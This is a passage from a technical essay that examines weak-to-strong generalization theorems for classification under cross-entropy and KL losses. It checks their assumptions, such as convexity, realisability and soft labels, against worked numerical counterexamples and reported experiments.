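The averages for "yes" and "no" are the same. It therefore makes no difference how often the true answer is "yes", as long as the frequency is the same on both inputs. If the correct probability were 0.55, the supervisor's loss would be 0.270 and the student's 0.027, and the gain would still be 0.243. (A student at 0.6 would do better than one at 0.663 in that case. The theorem compares the student with its supervisor, and says nothing about students trained on other losses.)

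Equality holds here because the student can move away from the target as well as towards it. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* proves that the inequality becomes an equality for every affine class, which is a class that contains the entire straight line through any two of its members, as far as probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Constant predictions form such a class. Unconstrained linear heads also did under squared loss, but they generally don't here because the sigmoid turns those lines into curves in the space of probabilities.

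### Limited labels and an imperfect representation

Theorem 3 of Yao and colleagues keeps the assumption of convexity but lets the student train on n random inputs and no longer requires realisability. Let ε be the loss of the ceiling model, the one that trains the same kind of head on true labels. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(F*‖F_sw) ≤ KL(F*‖F_w) − KL(F_sw‖F_w) + O(√ε) + O(√(C/n)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

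where F_sw is now the student trained on the n labels and C again measures the complexity of the student class.

The √ε term arises for the same reason as in regression, and the example shows its effect. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65. The ceiling model still gives 0.7 to both, with a loss ε of 0.006. The supervisor's labels have not changed, so the student still learns 0.663 and the misfit is still 0.243. But the gain falls by 0.076, about thirteen times ε, to 0.167. If the two correct probabilities are swapped, the gain rises by the same amount, to 0.319.

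The constants hidden in O(·) can be large. The proof assumes that every model gives every answer a probability of at least γ, which Yao and colleagues set to 0.001 in their experiments. One of the two terms in O(√ε) is then bounded by √(2ε)/γ. For a ceiling loss ε of 0.01, this bound is about 141, whereas a model that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693. The same step of the proof would allow log(1/γ) in place of 1/γ, which lowers the bound to about 1. That is still too large to establish an improvement in a two-class task.

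The terms in n shrink like n^(−1/2), faster than the n^(−1/4) of the corresponding theorem for squared loss, but the proof doesn't appear to establish the faster rate. It shows that an average of log-ratios between two students is small, and concludes that a differently weighted average of the same log-ratios is also small. This does not follow, because positive and negative log-ratios can cancel under one set of weights but not another. For example, +0.1 and −0.1 average to zero with equal weights, but if the second weight is negative, the two terms add instead of cancelling. Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses elsewhere, closes the gap but gives only the slower n^(−1/4) rate, which makes the theorem about as strong as its counterpart for regression.

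### Reverse cross-entropy does not inherit the guarantee

Swapping the arguments of cross-entropy gives a loss that looks like reverse KL but also rewards the student for being certain. Yao and colleagues extend their theorem to this loss in a corollary, which says that for k classes

XE(F*‖F_sw) ≤ ½(XE(F*‖F_w) − KL(F_sw‖F_w)) + log k

They consider log k negligible for two classes. It is 0.693, exactly the cross-entropy of a model that always answers 0.5.

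The corollary also fails in the two-input example. Suppose the student can give any single probability q between 0.001 and 0.999, a convex class that contains the target of 0.7. The swapped cross-entropy falls steadily as q rises, because the supervisor's average logit is positive, so the student ends up at 0.999. Its cross-entropy against the target is then 2.07, much worse than the supervisor's 0.857, while the right side of the corollary is 0.80. The corollary fails because its derivation omits the minus sign from the entropy, which reverses the effect of the entropy term.

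Reverse cross-entropy may still perform well in practice, where students train briefly from a pretrained starting point, but good results with it are not evidence for the theorem.

### Hard labels

Reverse KL also requires the supervisor's labels to be soft. KL(F_sw‖F_w) is infinite if the student gives any probability to an answer that the supervisor gives exactly zero, and hard labels give zero to every answer but one. A student that can match all the hard labels will therefore copy them and not improve on the supervisor. If the student must give the same value to two inputs with opposite hard labels, its loss is always infinite, so training has no finite minimum to reach.

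Labels that are merely close to zero or one cause a milder form of the problem. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses models trained on other models' outputs and describes the same mechanism: where the labelling model's probability approaches zero, the student must also give a low probability to avoid a large loss. If the supervisor's first label in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.999 and the second stays at 0.3, the student's prediction rises from 0.663 to 0.954. With a first label of 0.999999, it rises to 0.998.

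Both theorems assume that the supervisor's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes hard labels. That suits a model that outputs probabilities, but people usually just answer "yes" or "no". An experimenter can soften these answers by replacing 1 and 0 with less extreme values, but the student's predictions then depend on the values chosen. Suppose that the supervisor answers "yes" to six and "no" to four of ten inputs that the student cannot tell apart. If we soften the labels to 0.99 and 0.01, the student learns to predict "yes" with probability 0.715. If we use 0.999 and 0.001, that probability is 0.799. The theorem compares the student with the softened labels, whose cross-entropy also depends on the values chosen.

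The version of the inequality in *Parallel Optimization* requires only the supervisor and the student to stay away from the boundary, so the target may be hard, with all its probability on one class. This matters because most test questions have a single correct answer.

### Lower loss with lower accuracy

The theorem bounds cross-entropy, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju say that a link between misfit and accuracy "is not theoretically guaranteed". Accuracy can fall even when every assumption holds. Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 0.6 on both of two inputs, and the supervisor gives 0.6 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Averaging the supervisor's logits gives the student 0.29 on both inputs, so the student answers "no" to both, while the supervisor correctly favored "yes" on the first.

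The student's loss is 0.207, compared with 0.375 for the supervisor, and the gain of 0.168 equals the misfit, as the theorem requires. But accuracy falls, because the supervisor picks the more likely answer on one of the two inputs and the student picks it on neither. The loss still improves because the student makes two moderate errors instead of one severe one, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

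## What standard cross-entropy, or forward KL, guarantees

The theorem for reverse KL does not cover standard fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues try the same proof with the arguments of the divergence swapped, and find that one step fails.

Forward KL still has guarantees, but each is limited. If the student class is convex in logits, the student's gain over its supervisor is at least the misfit, but only when error is measured by a KL divergence with the target in the second argument. If the class is convex in probabilities, the student is never worse than its supervisor under the usual measure, which puts the target first, but the gain can be smaller than the misfit.

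### The step that fails

The proof for reverse KL rests on an identity for three functions. With the arguments swapped, it reads, for any function g,

KL(F_w‖g) = KL(F_w‖F_sw) + KL(F_sw‖g) + R(g)

where R(g) is the average over inputs of Σ (F_w − F_sw) log(F_sw / g), and the sum runs over the possible answers. KL(F_w‖F_sw) is the misfit, because it is what training minimised. Setting g = F* gives

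KL(F_w‖F*) − KL(F_sw‖F*) = misfit + R(F*)

The left side is a gain, but with the target in the second argument of the divergence. It is at least as large as the misfit if R(F*) is nonnegative.

Suppose, as before, that the class is convex in probabilities and contains the target. Then G_t = (1 − t)F_sw + tF* is also in the class. It cannot fit the supervisor better than the student does, so KL(F_sw‖G_t) + R(G_t) ≥ 0. The first term shrinks like t² as t → 0, so R(G_t)/t cannot be negative in the limit.

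Under reverse KL this finished the proof, because the extra term at G_t was t times the extra term at the target. But R(g) under forward KL contains the logarithm of g, and the logarithm of G_t does not change in proportion to t, so the sign of R near the student does not determine its sign at the target.

The sign changes in the following example. Two inputs are equally likely, and the student must give the second exactly half the probability of "yes" that it gives the first. The class of such students is convex in probabilities, since averaging two of their probability pairs gives another pair in the class. If the supervisor gives 0.6 and 0.1, minimising forward KL gives the student 0.5 and 0.25. Let the correct probabilities be 0.98 and 0.49, which the class contains.

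| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus student | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Rate at which the student's logit changes at the start of the line to the target | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Difference in logits between target and student | 3.89 | 1.06 |

With two answers, R(F*) is the negative of the average product of the first and third rows. For a tiny step, the second row replaces the third, and the two products are 0.192 and −0.192, which cancel, as they should at a minimum. For the whole distance, the products are 0.389 and −0.159, so R(F*) is −0.115.

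The misfit is only 0.046. KL(F_w‖F*) is 0.628 and KL(F_sw‖F*) is 0.697, so the student is worse than its supervisor in this direction, with a gain of −0.069. This happens even though the class is convex in probabilities, the target is realisable and training found the exact minimum.

### The extra assumption

The same group had already met this obstacle in a regression problem, in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They consider models that output one number between 0 and 1 for each input. They scale each model's outputs to sum to 1 over all inputs, then compare two models by KL. This KL therefore compares how the models distribute their total output across inputs, rather than how they distribute probability across the answers to one question.

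Their Theorem 3 needs the quantity

F⁺ = F*/F_sw − 1 − log(F*/F_sw)

This is zero where the student agrees with the target and positive everywhere else. The theorem assumes that the sum of (F_sw − F_w)F⁺ over all inputs is at most zero. In other words, F⁺ must be no larger on average under the student's distribution than under the supervisor's. Together with convexity and realisability, this gives

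KL(F_sw‖F*) ≤ KL(F_w‖F*) − KL(F_w‖F_sw)

Substituting log(F*/F_sw) = (F*/F_sw − 1) − F⁺ into R(F*) splits it into two parts. The part with F*/F_sw − 1 is linear in the target, so the optimality condition makes it nonnegative. The other part is the sum of (F_w − F_sw)F⁺, which is nonnegative by assumption. The same algebra works for classification, with averages over inputs and sums over answers.

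The paper's own, longer proof compares the straight line from the student to the target with a curved path, F_sw(F*/F_sw)^t, along which the logarithm changes in proportion to t. The curved path may leave the student class, and F⁺ measures how far it departs from the straight line.

An appendix restates the condition using the Itakura–Saito divergence, a Bregman divergence that sums terms of the form F⁺. That divergence is never negative when the weights are positive, but here the weight F_sw − F_w is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so the total can have either sign.

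Checking the condition requires knowing the target, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not always hold. It fails in the example above, where the total is 0.115. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the inequality. Their Theorem 4 keeps the condition but drops the realisability assumption and allows for a finite number of labels.

They also tested the inequality on 100 synthetic tasks in each of three settings, with linear heads on frozen networks. The gains clustered around the misfit but did not consistently exceed it. The pattern was similar when the target came first in the divergence. In a further test on students that could do worse than their supervisors, the student was better or worse by about the misfit in most cases. These results suggest that large violations of the inequality are uncommon in such tasks, but they do not show when the condition holds.

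### Classes that are convex in logits

Forward KL needs no extra condition if the class is convex in logits instead of probabilities, as it is for an ordinary linear head.

Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju holds for any Bregman divergence whose generating function φ meets mild conditions, and its inputs need not be probabilities. Take φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), where z is a logit. The slope of this function is the sigmoid, so the slope at a logit is the corresponding probability. Working out the gap between the curve and its tangent gives, for logits a and b,

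D(a, b) = KL(σ(b)‖σ(a))

where σ is the sigmoid. The arguments have changed places. With b the logit of 0.9 and a the logit of 0.7, the curve at a is 1.204 and the tangent drawn at b has fallen to 1.088. The gap is 0.116, which is KL(0.9‖0.7). With the negative entropy as φ, the same two probabilities in the same order gave KL(0.7‖0.9), or 0.154.

The theorem requires the student in the first argument of D during training. That is now forward KL, since D of the student's logit and the supervisor's logit is KL(F_w‖F_sw). The theorem's conclusion also has its arguments swapped:

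KL(F_sw‖F*) ≤ KL(F_w‖F*) − KL(F_w‖F_sw)

Yao and colleagues needed an extra assumption for this inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju list this divergence in a table of examples, but their corollary about cross-entropy concerns reverse KL, so the application to forward KL goes beyond it. With more than two classes, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces log(1 + eᶻ), and softmax replaces the sigmoid.

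For an unconstrained linear head, we can also prove the result directly. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to one weight is the average of (F_sw − F_w) times the feature that the weight multiplies. At the minimum, this average is zero for every feature. It is therefore also zero for any linear combination of features, including the difference between the student's logit and the target's. That makes R(F*) zero, and so

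KL(F_w‖F*) − KL(F_sw‖F*) = misfit

The gain equals the misfit exactly, as it does for linear heads under squared loss. The derivation also shows that if the head has a constant term, the student's average probability of "yes" must match the supervisor's. If the supervisor's average is too high, the student's will be too, however good its representation is.

Ordinary training of a linear head nearly meets the theorem's requirements, since it can find the minimum and the class is convex in the required sense. The remaining assumption is that the target's logit is linear in the student's features.

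The supervisor may give hard labels, because cross-entropy stays finite when a label is 0 or 1. In the earlier case of six "yes" and four "no" labels on inputs that the student cannot tell apart, the student learns a 0.6 probability of "yes". The guarantee still requires the loss to have a minimum, which rules out a student that can fit all the hard labels perfectly, because its weights would grow without limit.

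### Why the direction of the test matters

The inequality uses KL(F_sw‖F*), which penalizes a model for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the target. But an ordinary test uses cross-entropy with the target first, which penalizes a model for giving too little probability to correct answers.

Classifiers are most commonly scored against one-hot targets, which give one answer probability 1 and the rest 0. The guarantee is uninformative for these targets because KL(F_w‖F*) and KL(F_sw‖F*) are both infinite if the models give any probability to a wrong answer. A one-hot target also has infinite logits, so no linear head with finite weights can represent it.

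Even when the target has finite logits, the ordinary test loss can rise. Suppose the student's representation gives each of four equally likely inputs a single number, −2, −1, 1 or 2, which we can read as the strength of the evidence for "yes". The student's head has one weight and a constant term. The supervisor has access only to the sign of this number.

| Feature | Supervisor | Student | Target |
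|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |

The student's column shows the exact minimiser of cross-entropy on the supervisor's labels. The target is realisable because its logits, like the student's, are a multiple of the feature (about 4.6 for the target and 1.1 for the student). When the target is the second argument of the divergence, the loss is 0.616 for the supervisor and 0.595 for the student, and the gain of 0.021 equals the misfit. But ordinary cross-entropy against the target, which puts the target first, rises from 0.171 for the supervisor to 0.202 for the student.

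The head has to give the stronger evidence twice the logit of the weaker evidence. To fit labels that don't reflect this difference, it becomes more confident than the supervisor on the strong cases and less confident on the weak ones. On the ordinary test, it gets worse on the weak cases by more than it improves on the strong ones. Every prediction still rounds to the correct label, so accuracy does not change.

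This setup trains a standard head in the standard way, with a perfect representation and unlimited labels. Convexity in logits and realisability together therefore do not guarantee a lower test loss in the usual sense.

### Classes that are convex in probabilities

Standard cross-entropy does have a guarantee when the model class is convex in probabilities. The guarantee follows from the condition that Yao and colleagues reach just before their proof fails. They leave the forward KL case to future work, and the short derivation below is not theirs.

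Divide R(G_t) by t and let t go to zero. The logarithm turns into a ratio, and the requirement that the result not be negative becomes

average of Σ (F_w − F_sw)(F* − F_sw) / F_sw ≤ 0

Multiplying out the product gives F*F_w/F_sw, minus F_w, minus F*, plus F_sw. The probabilities of each model add up to 1 over the answers, so the last three terms contribute −1 in total. Hence

average of Σ F* · F_w / F_sw ≤ 1

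The left side is the expected value, over answers drawn from the target distribution, of F_w/F_sw, the ratio of the probability the supervisor gives an answer to the probability the student gives it. Training doesn't use the target, but because the target belongs to the class over which the student minimizes the training loss, reaching that minimum limits the expected ratio.

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

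average of Σ F* log(F_w / F_sw) ≤ log(average of Σ F* · F_w / F_sw) ≤ log 1 = 0

The expression on the far left is KL(F*‖F_sw) − KL(F*‖F_w). Therefore

KL(F*‖F_sw) ≤ KL(F*‖F_w)

and the same holds for cross-entropy. Under forward KL, with a class that is convex in probabilities and contains the target, the student is never worse than its supervisor on the ordinary test. The target may be one-hot, provided that the class contains it.

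The two tests give different results for the class in which the second input gets half the probability of the first. The student did worse than its supervisor when the target was the second argument of the divergence. With the target first, the student does better by 0.091, with a loss of 0.364 against the supervisor's 0.455.

Cross-entropy also gives a guarantee for mixtures of heads like those Mulgund and Pabbaraju train with reverse KL. The set of all weighted mixtures is convex in probabilities, so if it contains the target, the best mixture under cross-entropy does at least as well as the supervisor. Reverse KL is needed only for the stronger guarantee that the mixture improves on the supervisor by at least the misfit.

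The derivation also works when the target is slightly outside the class. Suppose the class contains a function g, and the target's probability is at most c times g's for every input and answer. The average ratio is then at most c, and the student's cross-entropy exceeds the supervisor's by at most log c. For example, if the correct probabilities on two inputs are 0.75 and 0.65 and the student must assign both the same probability, g = 0.682 gives c = 1.1, so the student can be worse by at most 0.095. Unlike the error terms in the theorems for limited labels, log c has no hidden constant.

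### A gain smaller than the misfit

The guarantee for probabilities ensures only that the gain is not negative. The gain can be exactly zero even when the misfit is large. Suppose there are three possible answers and the first is correct with certainty. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student must give the two wrong answers equal probability. Minimizing forward KL gives the student 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the gain is zero because the correct answer still has probability 0.6.

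The student and the supervisor have a misfit of 0.052, but they differ only in how they divide probability between two wrong answers. Both assign the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so the gain is zero. A student trained with reverse KL would have assigned it 0.634, and the gain and misfit would both have been 0.055, as the reverse-KL theorem requires for this class.

The two-input example used for squared loss and reverse KL shows the same weakness with only two answers. The supervisor gives 0.9 and 0.3, and the student must give both inputs the same probability. Minimising forward KL averages the supervisor's probabilities, so the student learns 0.6, the same value as under squared loss. The misfit is

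½ KL(0.9‖0.6) + ½ KL(0.3‖0.6) ≈ 0.205

A class of constant predictions is convex in both logits and probabilities, so both forward-KL guarantees apply. The reverse-KL student predicts 0.663 and has a misfit of 0.243. The table shows the gains for four possible targets, each of which has the same value on both inputs.

| Correct probability | Forward-KL student, target second | Forward-KL student, target first | Reverse-KL student, target first |
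|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.252 | 0.243 |
| 0.663 | 0.205 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| 0.7 | 0.205 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.171 | 0.243 |

When error is measured by KL divergence with the target as the second argument, the forward-KL student's gain equals its misfit, 0.205, whatever the target. In the ordinary test, where the target is the first argument, the gain depends on the target probability. The gain exceeds the misfit at 0.7 but is only 0.171 at 0.9, so the misfit bound fails there. The bound holds for target probabilities up to about 0.773. Even at a target probability of 1, the gain is 0.144, consistent with the guarantee that it cannot be negative.

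The last two columns also compare the two students. The forward KL student is right if the correct probability is 0.6, and the reverse KL student is right if it is about 0.663. They do equally well on the ordinary test when the correct probability is about 0.632, with forward KL better below that point and reverse KL better above it. So reverse KL is not the better choice for every task, even though its guarantee is stronger.

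Forward KL recovers the target if the supervisor's errors average out in probabilities, and reverse KL recovers it if they average out in logits. The labels 0.9 and 0.3 are compatible with either case, so an experimenter cannot tell from the labels alone which loss will do better.

The guarantees below, for both directions of KL, assume that the target is realisable and that training finds the exact minimum. In each, the misfit is the divergence that training minimised.

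| Training loss | Student class convex in | Guarantee | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(F_sw‖F_w) | Probabilities | Gain ≥ misfit | Target first, as in ordinary cross-entropy |
| Forward KL, KL(F_w‖F_sw) | Logits | Gain ≥ misfit | Target second; empty for one-hot targets |
| Forward KL, KL(F_w‖F_sw) | Probabilities | Gain ≥ 0 | Target first, as in ordinary cross-entropy |
| Forward KL, KL(F_w‖F_sw) | Probabilities, with the extra condition on F⁺ | Gain ≥ misfit | Target second |

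## Student classes that are not convex

The reverse-KL theorem needs a student class that is convex in probabilities, which ordinary fine-tuning does not provide. Suppose the student's representation turns each input into a single number x. One head gives "yes" the probability σ(x + 3) and another gives it σ(x − 3), where σ is the sigmoid. Averaging their probabilities gives the following:

| x | σ(x + 3) | σ(x − 3) | Average probability | Logit of the average |
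|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 3.72 |

The logit of a single head is a straight line in x, so it changes by the same amount from 0 to 3 as from 3 to 6. The logit of the two heads' average probability rises by 1.09 and then 2.63 over those intervals, so no single head can produce that average. Averaging the two logits instead gives x, and σ(x) is itself a single head.

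Yao and colleagues count linear heads as a convex class, but these heads generally don't meet the convexity requirement of their reverse-KL theorem. The proof averages models' outputs, which they define as vectors of probabilities. The heads' logits form a convex set, but their probabilities generally do not because, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju say, the sigmoid breaks convexity. Yao and colleagues take the lemma for the averaging step from Charikar and colleagues' work on regression, where the linear output was itself the prediction. There are exceptions, such as a representation that only sorts inputs into groups and lets the head set each group's probability freely.

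Full fine-tuning also changes the representation, so a single fine-tuned network generally cannot compute the average of two others. This is true whether we average probabilities, logits or regression outputs, so the class of fully fine-tuned students is generally not convex in any of these senses.

### A single head can end up worse

The missing assumption matters in the previous section's four-input example, where the supervisor outputs 0.15 on the two negative inputs and 0.85 on the two positive ones, and a single head can represent the target.

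When we train one head on reverse KL, the exact minimum is at 0.086, 0.235, 0.765 and 0.914. The student's cross-entropy against the target is 0.185, higher than the supervisor's 0.171. If the class were convex, the student's would be lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, 0.022. The target is realisable and the minimum is exact, so convexity is the only condition of the guarantee that fails.

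Letting the student use weighted averages of heads restores convexity, but in this example it also lets the student reproduce the supervisor's labels almost perfectly. A head with a weight of 20 gives almost exactly 0 to the negative inputs and 1 to the positive ones, and a head with zero weights gives 0.5 to everything. Mixing them 70 to 30 gives 0.15 and 0.85, which are the supervisor's labels.

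The mixture student therefore copies its supervisor, so misfit and gain are both zero. This is better than the single head, which performed worse than the supervisor, but mixing has made the class large enough to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

### A mixture of k heads

With two possible answers, representing every mixture exactly can take one more head than there are distinct inputs, which is impractical. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train k heads together with their mixing weights. If p₁, …, p_k are the heads' probabilities, the student predicts

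F_sw = λ₁p₁ + … + λ_k p_k

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. Their Theorem 4.3, in its version for c classes, says that

XE(F*‖F_sw) ≤ XE(F*‖F_w) − KL(F_sw‖F_w) + O(√(c/k))

The theorem assumes that a single head can represent the target and that training on reverse KL comes close enough to the minimum over all k-head mixtures. It also has a regularity condition on the lowest probability that any head in the class could give each answer for a given input. The inverse of this probability must have a finite average over inputs.

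Unconstrained linear heads fail the condition because large enough weights can push a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest enforcing the condition with a penalty on large weights. The penalty must be weak enough that the student can still represent the target, so it has to be weaker when the correct answers are more certain.

The proof uses random sampling, although the training does not. Let P be the mixture closest to the supervisor when the number of heads is unlimited. Its mixing weights add up to 1, so we can treat them as a probability distribution over heads. If we draw k heads independently from that distribution and average them equally, the expected result on every input is P's prediction. The variance is at most 1/(4k), because each draw gives a prediction between 0 and 1, which has a variance of at most ¼, and averaging k independent draws divides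 the variance by k.

The next step is to find out how much this randomness adds to the training loss. Reverse KL is the student's negative entropy plus terms that are linear in the student's probabilities, and the linear terms do not change on average. The curvature of the negative entropy is 1/p for each probability p. If no head ever gives an answer less than 1/ρ, the curvature is at most ρ, and the expected extra loss over c classes is at most

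½ · cρ · 1/(4k) = cρ/(8k)

At least one draw must have a loss no higher than the average, so the best mixture of k heads has a training loss within cρ/(8k) of the ideal.

It remains to translate training loss into test loss. By the projection inequality, the KL divergence from the k-head student to P is at most the extra training loss. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the difference in probabilities, but only through a square root, which is why 1/k becomes 1/√k. Dividing by the smallest possible probability then bounds the difference in log-probabilities, and therefore in cross-entropy. The total error term is

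cρ/(8k) + ½ρ^(3/2) · √(c/k)

(Mulgund and Pabbaraju define ρ as an average over inputs, but the last step of their proof needs a bound that holds on every input, which is how I have stated it in "no head ever gives an answer less than 1/ρ".)

With k = 100 heads, √(c/k) is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for 1,000. For comparison, a model that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69 with two classes and 6.9 with 1,000.

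Because of its constants, the bound is much weaker than it looks from these figures. Suppose there are two classes and no head gives either class a probability below 0.1, so ρ is 10. The error term at k = 100 is then 2.26, over three times the loss of uniform guessing, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 heads. With a thousand classes, some class must get a probability of 0.001 or less, so ρ is at least 1,000 and the error term exceeds 50,000.

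Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect from numerical calculations that ½ρ^(3/2) could be lowered to ½ρ for two classes. In the two-class example, that would still leave an error of 0.73. They also report that their experimental results were much closer to the ideal inequality than the theorem guarantees. The theorem shows that the error term due to non-convexity disappears as heads are added, but it does not guarantee an improvement at any practical k.

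Mixtures are also harder to train. Suppose a mixture of two heads fits the labels better than any single head. Swapping the heads, along with their mixing weights, gives the same predictions and the same loss. Halfway between these two settings, the heads are identical, so the model is a single head and its loss is higher. A convex loss cannot be higher there than at both ends, so training is non-convex even with cross-entropy, and gradient descent may not reach the minimum that the theorem assumes.

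### Averaging over supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (ICML 2026) drops the assumptions of convexity and realisability, but it guarantees a gain only on average over possible training runs. It treats the supervisor and student as a random pair because a supervisor trained on a different data sample, or from different starting weights, would have given different labels.

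The derivation starts from the three-point identity, gain = misfit + r. Now fix the student and average over all the supervisors that could have produced it, weighting each by its probability given that student. The supervisor enters r only through φ′(F_w), its logits in the case of KL, so averaging simply replaces them with their mean. Call the prediction with these mean logits M, the average supervisor. Averaging over students as well gives

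expected gain = expected misfit + average of (F* − F_sw)(φ′(F_sw) − φ′(M))

The paper's Theorem 4.1 limits the last term with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

expected gain ≥ expected misfit − ε₁

where ε₁ is the product of two root-mean-square distances, one between the student's and the target's probabilities and the other between the student's logits and M's. The result assumes nothing about the student class or about how well training minimised its loss. It promises an improvement only if ε₁ is smaller than the expected misfit. If the student equals M, ε₁ is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit.

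A bias-variance decomposition explains why M is a better model for the student than the supervisor it was given. For any fixed function g,

average of D(g, F_w) = D(g, M) + V

where V is the average of D(M, F_w). This is the three-point identity again. Its extra term contains the difference between the logits of M and F_w, which averages to zero.

Setting g = F* splits the supervisors' expected loss into a bias, D(F*, M), and a variance, V. The bias comes from errors that remain when the supervisors are averaged, and the variance comes from differences among the supervisors. A student that copies its supervisor has both, but a student equal to M has only the bias. The lay summary of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* therefore recommends learning the common signal behind weak supervision rather than imitating one teacher.

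For KL divergence, this version of the theorem uses the usual measure of error, with the target as the first argument, and reverse KL for misfit. A second inequality swaps the arguments in every divergence, so the target comes second and misfit is forward KL. In this inequality, M averages the supervisors' probabilities instead of their logits.

Requiring the student to equal M is stricter than it looks, because M averages only over supervisors that could have produced this particular student. If the supervisor can be identified from the student's weights, M is that supervisor, so the student can equal M only by copying it, and the gain is zero. The gain can be positive only if different supervisors lead to the same student.

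### What the average hides

The running example, with its labels of 0.9 and 0.3, meets this condition. Suppose another, equally likely training sample would have produced a supervisor that gives 0.3 and 0.9. Under reverse KL, the student learns 0.663 from either supervisor, so it equals M, and the expected gain equals the misfit of 0.243 for any target.

| Correct probabilities | Gain with labels 0.9 and 0.3 | Gain with labels 0.3 and 0.9 | Average gain |
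|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.167 | 0.319 | 0.243 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | −0.214 | 0.700 | 0.243 |

Only the target in the top row is realisable. In the bottom row, one supervisor is exactly right, and its student does worse than it by 0.214. The average improvement is still positive because the other supervisor is badly wrong and its student improves on it by 0.700.

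Someone with a single supervisor gets one of these two gains but cannot tell from the theorem which one. The theorem also does not limit the worst loss or how often a student does worse than its supervisor. The projection theorems, by contrast, hold for each supervisor separately.

### Larger students

The paper gives one setting in which the student provably approaches M. The loss is squared error, so M is an average of predictions. The supervisor is a linear function of d input numbers, whose weights are random with variance B around some mean. The student has a layer of fixed random features and a trained linear head with a penalty on large weights. It receives n = γd labels, for a fixed γ below 1.

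As d grows and the number of student features grows faster, the expected misfit tends to B(1 − γ) and the error term tends to zero, so the expected gain also tends to B(1 − γ). With half as many labels as input numbers, this limit is B/2.

This happens because n labels determine the supervisor's weights in only n of the d directions. The student copies the supervisor in those directions and predicts roughly zero in the others, where the supervisor's weights are mostly noise. With more labels, the student copies more of the noise, so its advantage over the supervisor shrinks.

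The example provides little evidence about learning from a useful supervisor. In the theorem, the total size of the mean weights stays bounded as d grows, so the average supervisor's predictions shrink to zero. In the limit, the labels are pure noise, and a student that always predicted zero would gain B, which is more than the trained student gains.

In this setting, increasing the student's size makes an improvement easier to guarantee but does not make the improvement larger. Growing the student reduces the misfit towards its limit, and the paper describes B(1 − γ) as the minimum to which the gain converges.

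### Tests with full fine-tuning

The experiments trained all the weights of language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, so the convex theory does not cover them. The researchers made five separate subsets of 10,000 examples from Amazon product reviews. They used half of each subset to train a supervisor on true labels and gave the other half weak labels for training the student. Some students learned from one supervisor, and others learned from an ensemble. To produce the ensemble's labels, the researchers averaged the supervisors' log-probabilities and rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to 1.

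Students of the ensemble consistently had a lower test loss, mainly because their variance was lower. The gap between the two kinds of student was smaller for larger students, which the paper takes as a sign that larger students come closer to the average supervisor. However, most of the loss was bias, and Qwen-7B had a lower loss than Qwen-14B, so larger students were not always better.

The comparison is weak evidence for the theorem. By the decomposition above, averaged labels have a lower expected loss than a single supervisor's labels, so a student that copied its labels perfectly would also have done better when trained on the ensemble's. The ensemble also uses more true labels, since each supervisor trained on its own subset. It averages over all supervisors, not just those that could have produced a given student.

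### Cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy

The paper also rewrites its theorem in terms of reverse cross-entropy. In this form, a student entropy term weakens the bound, so the paper concludes that confident students are more likely to improve. The inequality alone does not support this, because making the student more confident also changes the reverse cross-entropy and ε₁. An overconfident student can be much worse than its supervisor, as in the earlier example with a prediction of 0.999.

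The paper also claims that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to low confidence in the supervisor's labels. In one test, the researchers moved every label towards 0.5, shrinking its distance from 0.5 to as little as a thousandth of the original. Students trained on reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained on ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy. According to a proposition in the paper, such shrinking doesn't change the best student under reverse cross-entropy, but the proof assumes that the original labels are nearly certain.

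When labels differ in confidence, moving them all closer to 0.5 can reverse the best student's answer. Suppose a student must give the same answer to three inputs labelled 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2. The logits add up to 4.13, so reverse cross-entropy pushes the student towards answering "yes" with probability 1. Halving each label's distance from 0.5 gives 0.7495, 0.35 and 0.35. The logits now add up to −0.14, which pushes the student towards answering "no" with probability 1.

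On unaltered labels, neither loss was consistently better. The table counts the supervisor–student pairs in which each loss gave the higher test accuracy. CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF are datasets of preferences between chatbot replies, the first about harmlessness and the second about helpfulness.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy higher | Reverse cross-entropy higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 5 | 1 | 0 |
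| HH-RLHF | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two losses on ImageNet were far apart. With AlexNet supervising a DINO ResNet-50, accuracy was 61.7% under cross-entropy and 44.7% under reverse cross-entropy.

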